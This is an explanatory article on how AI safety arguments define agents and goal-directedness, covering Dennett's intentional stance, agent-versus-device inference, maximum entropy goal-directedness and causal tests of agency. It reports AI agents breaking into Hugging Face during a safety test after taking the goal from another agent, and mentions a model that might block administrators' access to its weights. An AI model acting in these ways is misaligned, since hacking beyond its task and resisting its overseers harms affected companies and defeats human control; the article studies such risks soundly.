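# What counts as an agent or an intelligence: definitions of goal-directed physical systems in arguments about AI safety

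## Why arguments about AI need a definition of an agent

In artificial intelligence, biology and philosophy, an agent is a system whose behaviour is directed at a goal. A person looking for their keys is an agent and a falling brick is not. There is no agreed boundary between those two cases, and people who write about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about which machines are agents. The disagreement matters because the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe apply only to agents.

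A recent case shows the difficulty. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass an internal safety test. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) writes that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not from a human.

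Levine describes an old reflex to say that software has no goals and that any goal belongs to the person who runs it. Levine thinks the reflex is right about calculators and compilers. It fits this case badly, since people assigned the test and not the break-in. But saying that the agents themselves pursued a goal can mean several things. The weakest claim is that talk of goals helps predict what the agents do. This claim relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A stronger claim is that the agents would have dropped the break-in if it had stopped helping with the test. Another is that something inside them represented the break-in as an outcome to bring about. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others. Someone who had read only a log of the agents' actions might have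 good grounds for the first claim and none for the last.

### Where the argument for AI risk uses the word

The usual case for AI risk leans on the answer. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a standard version ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do by thinking). The core worry, as Ngo introduces it, is that people might build autonomous agents that are much more intelligent than humans and whose goals conflict with human ones. Spelled out, with the words that need defining in italics, the argument has four steps:

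1. People will build AI systems much more *intelligent* than humans, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those systems will be autonomous *agents* that pursue long-term, large-scale *goals*.
3. By default those *goals* will differ from what people want.
4. Such *agents* will gain control of humanity's future through superhuman *intelligence*, technology and coordination.

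Two well-known theses help connect the steps, and both are about goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It implies that step 1 does not undermine step 3. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. It supports the inference from step 3 to step 4.

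Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, begins with the claim that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems". The premises use the word "agentic" but not "intelligent". Thorstad remarks in passing that many arguments of this family assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals, and that this may not be obvious. Ngo ranks his own four steps by how confident he is in each, given the ones before it, and he is least confident in step 2, the step about agents.

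### A mouse, some cheese and the basic terms

The technical literature shares a small vocabulary, which Levine defines in general form. A mouse in a T-shaped maze can illustrate it. The mouse stands at the fork, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm. Everything outside the mouse (the walls, the cheese, the scent) is its environment. The mouse cannot see the cheese, but it gets an observation, a whiff from one side, which is the correct side 80% of the time. Then it acts by turning left or right.

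A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on what the system has observed so far. Levine writes it π(*a* | *h*), the probability of action *a* given the history *h* of everything the system has seen and done. In this maze the history is a single whiff, so only four policies involve no randomness: following the smell, going against it, always turning left, and always turning right.

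A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for those the system prefers. For the mouse, it could be 1 if the mouse finds the cheese and 0 if not. A policy's expected utility is then its average score over many runs, which is 0.8 for following the smell. The mouse may also have a world-model of how smells relate to cheese and where each turn leads. This model may be explicit or only implied by the mouse's behaviour, and it can be wrong. If someone smears cheese on the wall of the empty arm, the mouse will walk the wrong way even though its goal hasn't changed.

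Reinforcement learning, which Levine calls the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores a system's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. The reward function serves as the utility function during training. It is a separate question whether the trained system wants the reward, in any sense of "wants".

### From torpedoes to software

None of these terms specifies what makes a policy goal-directed. An early and influential attempt to define goal-directedness, in both machines and animals, came out of the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft device that would predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication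 in animals and machines. That essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), classified behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure.

They classified behaviour in steps. It is passive when all the energy in the output comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, and active when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though people design clocks for a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful, and it works by negative feedback, using signals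 from the target to measure how far off course it is and correct its path. They also distinguished the amoeba, which only follows the source it reacts to, from the cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be.

This is already a workable definition, and a broad one, since a thermostat meets it. It also has a soft spot that its authors saw. "May be interpreted" by whom, and on what grounds? They conceded that the phrase left the definition "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because it was useful, and because purpose in voluntary human action was, they held, a physiological fact and no matter of interpretation. Tying purpose to feedback gained them precision, though not everywhere. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for any report from the fly to correct it, and the essay files the strike under purposeful behaviour without feedback, having just said that all purposeful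 behaviour may be considered to require some. (The frog did see the fly before it struck, which is perhaps what they had in mind.)

By the 1990s, computer scientists were using the word "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarises the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, in which an agent is expected to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A rational agent also acts to achieve the best expected outcome. The field did not settle on this definition. In the same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned, in a passage Bent quotes, that "agent" might become a "noise term".

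Software companies now use the word "agent" for something more concrete. A language model by itself maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing afterwards. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes an agent as a language model placed in a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, with a memory and tools such as web search. Foster contrasts this with older automation, such as a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a desired state. The operator carries out corrections that a developer wrote in advance, whereas a language-model agent works out a course of action after it has received the goal.

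The slogan describes a real change in what engineers have to manage, but as a definition it leaves "pursues a goal" unexplained, and that was the puzzling phrase in the Hugging Face case. Most company definitions avoid it. Anthropic's 2024 definition refers to language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The software firm LangChain requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next.

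Bent argues that using "agent" so loosely makes research hard to compare and reproduce, and may leave policymakers writing rules on incomplete definitions. Two papers at the same conference had "agents" in their titles. One described a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions, and the other described systems trained by reinforcement learning to play hide and seek. Bent would reserve the word for systems that change their environment measurably and persistently, pursue adaptive goals through multi-step planning, and keep an updated representation of their surroundings. Bent would then grade those systems on five scales, including autonomy. The definition excludes basic chatbots and presumably thermostats, and the grades would help anyone comparing products. But a system's goals may be "externally specified or internally generated", and the proposal gives no way to identify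 the internally generated ones.

### The trivial-goal problem

It is hard to tell whether a system has a goal, because anyone can find a goal for anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling down the hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. One could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. These goals are trivial because someone fits them to the system after the fact, and they predict nothing new.

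The problem has an exact form in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to find the reward function behind behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls the key obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that many different reward functions would make the observed policy optimal. The worst case is a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then scores the same and so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that this reward function is always among the possible solutions.

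The mouse shows how far the trouble goes. Here is the average score of each policy under four candidate goals, each worth 1 when the mouse achieves it, except the zero reward, which never pays:

| Policy | Find the cheese | Turn left | Zero reward | Turn towards the smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Go against the smell | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
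| Always right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A mouse that always turns left can be described as seeking cheese with mediocre results or as turning left perfectly. The goal in the zero column ranks all policies equally, so it fits all four mice. The goal in the last column is "turn towards the smell". For a mouse that follows its nose, this is the trivial goal of doing exactly what it did. But every figure in the cheese column equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the figure in the last column, so the two goals rank all policies the same way. No one can tell which of the two goals this mouse has by watching it in this maze, however long they watch.

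Ng and Russell suggested a heuristic of preferring the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well, but not the other trivial goal, turning towards the smell. In this maze, following the smell beats the next-best policy by 0.3 if the goal is cheese and by 0.5 if the goal is to turn towards the smell. If the mouse is in fact after cheese, the heuristic picks the wrong goal.

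A better way to separate the two is to change the maze so that the scent comes from the wrong arm most of the time, let the mouse learn this, and see which way it turns. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, gives mathematical support for this idea. It notes that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, but that for a class of problems in which the system also gains from acting somewhat randomly, its behaviour across sufficiently different environments does. Abel and colleagues would still object that every remedy brings in a principle from outside the behaviour, which somebody has to choose.

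To solve this problem, a definition of an agent has to rule out the rock's goal without ruling out the mouse's. Otherwise everything counts as an agent, and step 2 of the risk argument is true even of harmless objects such as paperweights, so it gives us no reason for concern.

### Six test cases

Six systems put pressure on a definition in different places.

- A rock rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom from many starting points. Hardly anyone wants to count it as an agent, so a definition that admits it needs a good excuse.
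- A thermostat corrects errors by feedback, for one number in one room. Levine puts it low on a scale of agency that rises through a chess engine to a human being.
- A tree grows towards the light without a nervous system. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post that applies the 1943 essay to AI, counts plants as purposeful, but asks whether a plant is active, because it spends stored energy, or passive, because the energy came from the sun. The answer depends on where one draws the plant's boundary.
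- A bacterium swims towards food, and it also builds and repairs its own body, which a thermostat does not.
- A game-playing network is a neural network trained to choose moves. Its reward is a fact about its training and may not be its goal. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in which a system learned to open chests with keys and then, in settings full of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests.
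- A language-model agent can state a goal in plain English, as none of the others can, and it can take a goal over from a message, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. The statement is evidence of a new sort, but it is also one more piece of behaviour, and a definition has to say how much it counts for when the agent's actions point elsewhere.

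## Agents as systems best predicted by assigning them a goal

One way to rule out trivial goals is to count a system as an agent only if assigning it a goal helps people predict its behaviour. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the best-known defence of this idea. Computer scientists have since turned it into formulas that can measure, for example, how goal-directed a mouse in a maze is.

### Three stances

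Dennett distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, that assumption may fail, and predicting what it will do requires the physical stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally on both.

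The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. Dennett also applies it to clams, apple trees and thermostats, and he quotes an electrician who explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. Applying the stance this widely invites the trivial-goal problem, which Dennett raises himself with the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that the attribution gives us "no predictive power" that we did not already have, because everyone knew the lectern would do nothing and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

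A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes that a chess computer has the goal of winning can rule out the rest without knowing anything about its circuits.

One could object that this only reflects human limits. A being with enough computing power could predict the chess machine, or a person, from physics alone, without mentioning goals. Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett using the example of Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by countless other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who does not see this has missed a real pattern. On this view, observers can choose whether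 to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses information theory to define a pattern. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. A simple rule with many exceptions may serve someone better than a complicated rule with few, depending on how much harm errors do them and how much effort the calculation takes.

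Dennett's strongest case for the intentional stance is a chess-playing computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to how many of their neighbours are on. That rule is the whole physics of this world, and anyone can apply it without error. But predicting the computer's next move that way would mean tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who guesses that the pattern is a chess computer can work out its most likely move in their head, though they may be wrong if the program plays badly. Assigning the computer a goal is therefore useful even when its physics is fully known.

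Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a condition that helps with borderline cases, which is that the goal should unite cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The goal of getting food unites these cases, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A thermostat does poorly on this test because it closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, and a description of that mechanism covers everything the goal would.

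### Agents and devices

We can use Bayes' rule to judge whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than some other description. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, which maps inputs to outputs by a rule, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which pursues a utility function.

They start from three of Dennett's examples. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground would still leave its parabolic path to be explained, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. For a thermostat, "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting", so it is a borderline case between device and agent. Their game-playing computer is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It contains a policy network, a neural network that picks moves and plays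 at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but its goal of winning at Go can be stated in one line. On this definition, a system can be an agent even if it only reacts to the board and nothing inside it plans or represents winning.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Record what the system observes and what it does at each moment.
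2. Collect the candidate devices. Each rule *d* gives some probability to the recorded actions. Average these probabilities, weighting each rule by how plausible it was beforehand, and call the result M_d.
3. Collect the candidate agents. For each utility function, work out the best action at every moment. Assume that an agent with that utility function takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and average over all values of ε, since nobody knows how careless the agent is. Then average over the utility functions and call the result M_g.
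4. Start with even odds between the two hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Assigning a goal to a system can make its behavior much easier to predict. Suppose a system with four possible moves takes the single best move for some goal at each of 25 steps. Under the paper's formula, that goal gives this sequence of moves a probability of 1/26, while random choice gives it a probability of about one in 10^15. Even if four goals were equally plausible beforehand, the hypothesis that the system is an agent would still give the sequence a probability of at least 1/104.

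It is hard to decide which rules to include among the devices and how to weight them. One could include every computer program and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can imitate any agent if it contains a general routine that works out what a given goal calls for. That routine has a fixed length, so the agent hypothesis could only ever gain a limited advantage, however long anyone watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for computing time, which gives less weight to programs that plan. This is closer to Dennett's view, in which attributing goals is justified because it makes prediction easier. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its own planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent, and they propose giving goals less weight to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective, and it does depend on all of these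 choices.

### Triangles and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device could react only to its own last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path under the two hypotheses, where a lower number means a better prediction. The odds in the last column are calculated from the difference between the two numbers.

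| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 3 × 10^8 to 1 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 10^11 to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 10^5 to 1 |
| Changes balloons midway, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, about 10^12 to 1 |
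| Changes balloons midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 7 × 10^14 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to how hard the blue balloon is to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. A short straight line is also easy to describe as a reaction ("keep going").

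Whether the path that changes balloons midway counts as an agent's depends on whether an agent's goal can change. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, half of the path looks badly mistaken, and the odds favor the device hypothesis by a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so that switches become less likely over time, and the odds favored the agent hypothesis instead. Human beings change their minds often enough to make this allowance sensible, but it is still a modelling choice.

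The path along the walls is a similar case. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but the list of goals contained only balloons, so the agent hypothesis could not use that goal. On the random path, both hypotheses did slightly worse than guessing each move with a four-sided die, which would have scored 138.6. The method has no "neither" option, so its 92% for "device" means only that the device hypothesis did less badly than the agent hypothesis.

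### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how goal-directed a system is, whereas Orseau and colleagues judge whether a system is an agent. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In the paper's example, the variables are the cheese's location, the direction the mouse moves, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse's movement is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the mouse is trying to get the cheese.

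To test that, one needs to know what trying would look like, including trying and often failing. MacDermott and colleagues take each level of success that is possible, such as getting the cheese 60% or 90% of the time. For each level they pick the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The most random policy is the one that assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. They then ask which of these model policies best predicts the real mouse, and how much better it does than a model that chooses uniformly at random. As a formula:

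MEG_U(π) = max over *m* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log *m*(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and *m* ranges over the model policies for the utility function U. The sum is over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before it decides, |dom(D)| is the number of options it has, and E_π is an average over the system's actual behavior.

In a simple example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Unlike the mouse in the T-shaped maze, which had an unreliable smell to go on, this one has good information but sometimes goes the wrong way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The model policies go towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β is a "rationality parameter". When β is 0, the model goes either way with equal probability, and when β is infinite, it always goes towards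 the cheese. The best match is β = log 2, which gives exactly 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50 under this model, and log ½ = −0.69 under a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The score uses natural logarithms, so 0.69 equals one bit. The less reliable mouse, which goes the right way four times out of five, scores only a little over a quarter of a bit, because the score measures evidence of a goal and a coin flip would pick the right way half the time.

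MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure.

- Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. This is why they use a whole family of model policies. With β fixed at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would change how well the model predicts a perfect mouse (from −0.13 to −0.018), although nothing about the mouse has changed.
- The score is never below zero and never above the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions. A system that acts uniformly at random scores zero. A system that follows the unique best policy, or the unique worst one, gets the maximum.
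- If a system's decisions cannot influence the utility function, its score is zero.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always finds it, and one that avoids it with probability 0.8 scores 0.19. Rescaling includes multiplying by −1, so the score is the same whether a system pushes toward an outcome or away from it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and mention that one could give a minus sign to systems that do worse than chance. Without that sign, anyone using the score alone to look for dangerous goals could not tell whether a system was trying to cause an outcome or prevent it.

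Of the four mice in the T-shaped maze, the one that always turns left scores zero for finding cheese, since it does no better than chance. The one that follows the smell scores the full 0.69, even though it finds the cheese only 80% of the time, because no policy available to it would do better. But it also scores 0.69 for the trivial goal "turn towards the smell". In that maze the two goals differ only by a rescaling and a constant, so no score with the first property can distinguish them.

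### When nobody knows the goal

Researchers often have no particular goal in mind to test. They might suspect, for example, that a system that recommends content is trying to influence its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues search through a class of utility functions and report the highest score they find. Their program raises β if the real system does better on a candidate utility function than the model policy does, and lowers it if the real system does worse. It also adjusts the utility function to improve the prediction.

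Searching for a goal after the fact can produce trivial goals, so the set of candidate goals must be restricted. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because it can be described as having the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only goals about a chosen set of variables that excludes the actions, such as the states of the environment. A language model's actions are the text it outputs, so, as they say, scoring it on that text would not be very insightful. One would need to score it on something the text is supposed to bring about.

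The experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. One experiment used policies that were optimal except for random moves, and raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score for the best goal that the search could find fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. The same policy may score so differently on the two goals because of how the measure models mistakes. In its model, a policy makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, but the policies in this experiment moved at random just as often next to the cliff as anywhere else.

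The other experiment made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four, and used an optimal policy each time. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by saying that success is weaker evidence of trying when more policies succeed, though this does not explain the small rise at the end. The score for the best goal found by the search stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. An optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that covers only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the reward it was optimising. With four goal squares, this incorrect goal therefore scores higher than the true one.

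### Objections to prediction as a test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) interpret the approach of Orseau and colleagues as defining an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by using an objective. They object that this fails for very small choices. If a system only ever goes left or right, a goal cannot shorten the description of its behaviour, which is already as short as possible. This objection does not apply to MEG, which compares predictions with chance and so still gives a perfect mouse a score of 0.69. However, MEG scores are not directly comparable across problems of different sizes, since 0.69 is a perfect score for one two-way choice but would be very low for a game of Go.

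Their other objection is that a method that looks only at what a system does may mistake an accident for an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water. Dennett's answer to the lectern helps to some extent. The rock does only one thing, so it can be described as the simplest possible device, and assigning it a goal predicts nothing more. With MEG, the result depends on the modeller's choices. If the modeller treats the rock's size as a "decision" with ten possible values, of which only one blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of log 10, or about 2.3, as would a plug that a plumber had cut to size.

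Kenton and colleagues would distinguish the rock from the plumber by asking what would happen if the pipe were wider, and they base their definition of an agent on this kind of question. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree. Their measure describes behaviour only in situations that actually occur, but they suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones, and they leave that to future work.

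In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and use variations on the mouse example to argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

In one example, a mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. A related example replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. Nothing the mouse or the stone does affects whether it gets cheese, so by the zero-influence property both score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but add that a score of zero for every possible behaviour does not prove the mouse has no goal. That is correct, and MacDermott and colleagues would agree, because they describe their score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of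 evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Still, the score for cheese is zero even when a mouse looks highly goal-directed, searching every corner for cheese that someone has taken away.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it turns. They say that whether the zero-influence property still applies depends on how one sets up the model, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states on the way. The proof of the property is clearer on this than its wording. It shows that when all policies have the same expected utility, the only model policy left is the uniformly random one, so the score must be zero. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, all policies have the same expected utility, whatever arrows the diagram contains. If utility also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, its choices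 make a difference, and a score above zero would be right.

It is harder to determine how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and cream cheese might also do. It might want to eat the cheese now, secure it for later, or simply stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how anyone can distinguish a system that aims at a state with certain features from one that aims at a state with those features and one more. They compare this to a language model that might be trying to block administrators' access to its weights, where the exact goal could matter a great deal.

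The zero-influence property does not help here, because the mouse can influence all of these things. The same problem appears in the CliffWorld result, where the narrower goal scored higher than the true one, and in a theorem that MacDermott and colleagues prove. If a system affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. They present this as an advantage, because one need not look far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness. But it also means that one cannot tell from the score which of the two outcomes the system is pursuing.

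Experiments can answer some of these questions, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese. But the possible refinements are endless, and Dennett would not expect otherwise. He argues that even people's desires are often less precise than the words they use, as when someone orders baked beans without wanting a particular number of them. He therefore treats the lack of a precise answer as a fact about goals, not a failure of the method. A philosopher of mind can accept this more easily than an engineer who needs to know whether a system wants to finish its task or to finish its task without interruption.

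In the last variation, two mice can see each other's moves. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To choose well, each has to reason about the other's reasoning. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the causal diagram then contains a loop, which MEG does not allow, and that the game-theoretic methods for such cases become unmanageable as the number of options grows. One can remove the loop by letting each mouse respond only to the other's previous move, or by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating that mouse as part of the environment. But good play for one mouse would still depend on what the other is doing, and the zero-influence property does not address this. AI agents that work in large groups face the same difficulty.

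Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score of this kind shows how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They disagree with Orseau and colleagues less than their title suggests. They do not object to such scores as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions behind them, and Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective. Dennett would add that once someone has fixed the assumptions, how well the model fits is no longer a matter of opinion.

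Another objection concerns AI risk. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) recommends Dennett's view to people who work on AI safety, and proposes that they ask how useful it is to treat a system as an agent rather than whether it "is" one. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that this cannot support the prediction, central to arguments for AI risk, that a system will do something new and disastrous when people release it into the world. The intentional stance has so far predicted the system well only in situations where no disaster occurred, which gives no reason to expect the same goal to predict what the system does where pursuing that goal would be catastrophic. jbkjr answers that one can also require the prediction to hold in new situations, but agrees that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside, and Shah accepts this.

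An example in *Real Patterns* shows that more data of the same kind does not remove the worry. Brown and Jones each have a working account of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most things and both predict her well, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's does not. Dennett thinks that even her death need not prove Brown right, since each account was bound to make some errors and Jones can count this as one of his. Developers are in much the same position if they have watched an AI system behave well for months but disagree about what it would do with much more power.

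## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. Testing this requires changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether its policy changes, because watching the system for longer does not show what it would do if those effects were different.

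The rock that happens to block a pipe fails this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets the price that brings in the most profit passes, because it would charge a different price if customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out.

Psychologists who study animal learning have long used a similar test. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that they classify an animal's behaviour as goal-directed if the animal changes it when the link between action and outcome changes, or when the outcome loses its appeal. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a typical experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenters then make the food unattractive. A rat that has had moderate training presses less, while one that has had extensive training keeps pressing, apparently out of habit. The two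 rats' lever presses before the change might look the same.

### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle, and its decision D is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. X is the square where it ends up. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The causal diagram is D → X → U.

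This diagram shows what affects what in a single run, but not what the mouse would do if the iciness were different. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the iciness *p*, the mechanism of U is the cheese probability *q*, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An intervention can target either kind of variable. Picking up the mouse and putting it on the left square in one run changes X, while making the floor icier in every run changes the mechanism of X, and the mouse can learn about that change.

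People who build causal models often assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For instance, the law relating altitude to temperature stays the same from country to country, even though the altitudes differ. Decisions break this assumption, because the mouse's policy depends on the ice and the cheese. In the extended diagram, arrows therefore run from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D, even though D happens before X and U. They run in this direction because the mouse responds to what it has learned about how its choices turn out.

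Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. Here is what happens when the mechanisms change:

| Moves as intended (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Going right succeeds | Going left succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
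| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese and learns of the change starts going left. A mouse that always goes right keeps doing so, and its success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Before the change, the two mice behave identically and both get the top score for maximum entropy goal-directedness. As the last row shows, if experimenters only lower *q* to 0.6, even a perfectly rational cheese-seeker keeps going right, so they may wrongly conclude that it does not care about cheese.

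### Finding decisions and utilities

The full method does not require anyone to specify the decision variable or the goal in advance.

1. Choose the variables and their mechanisms.
2. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
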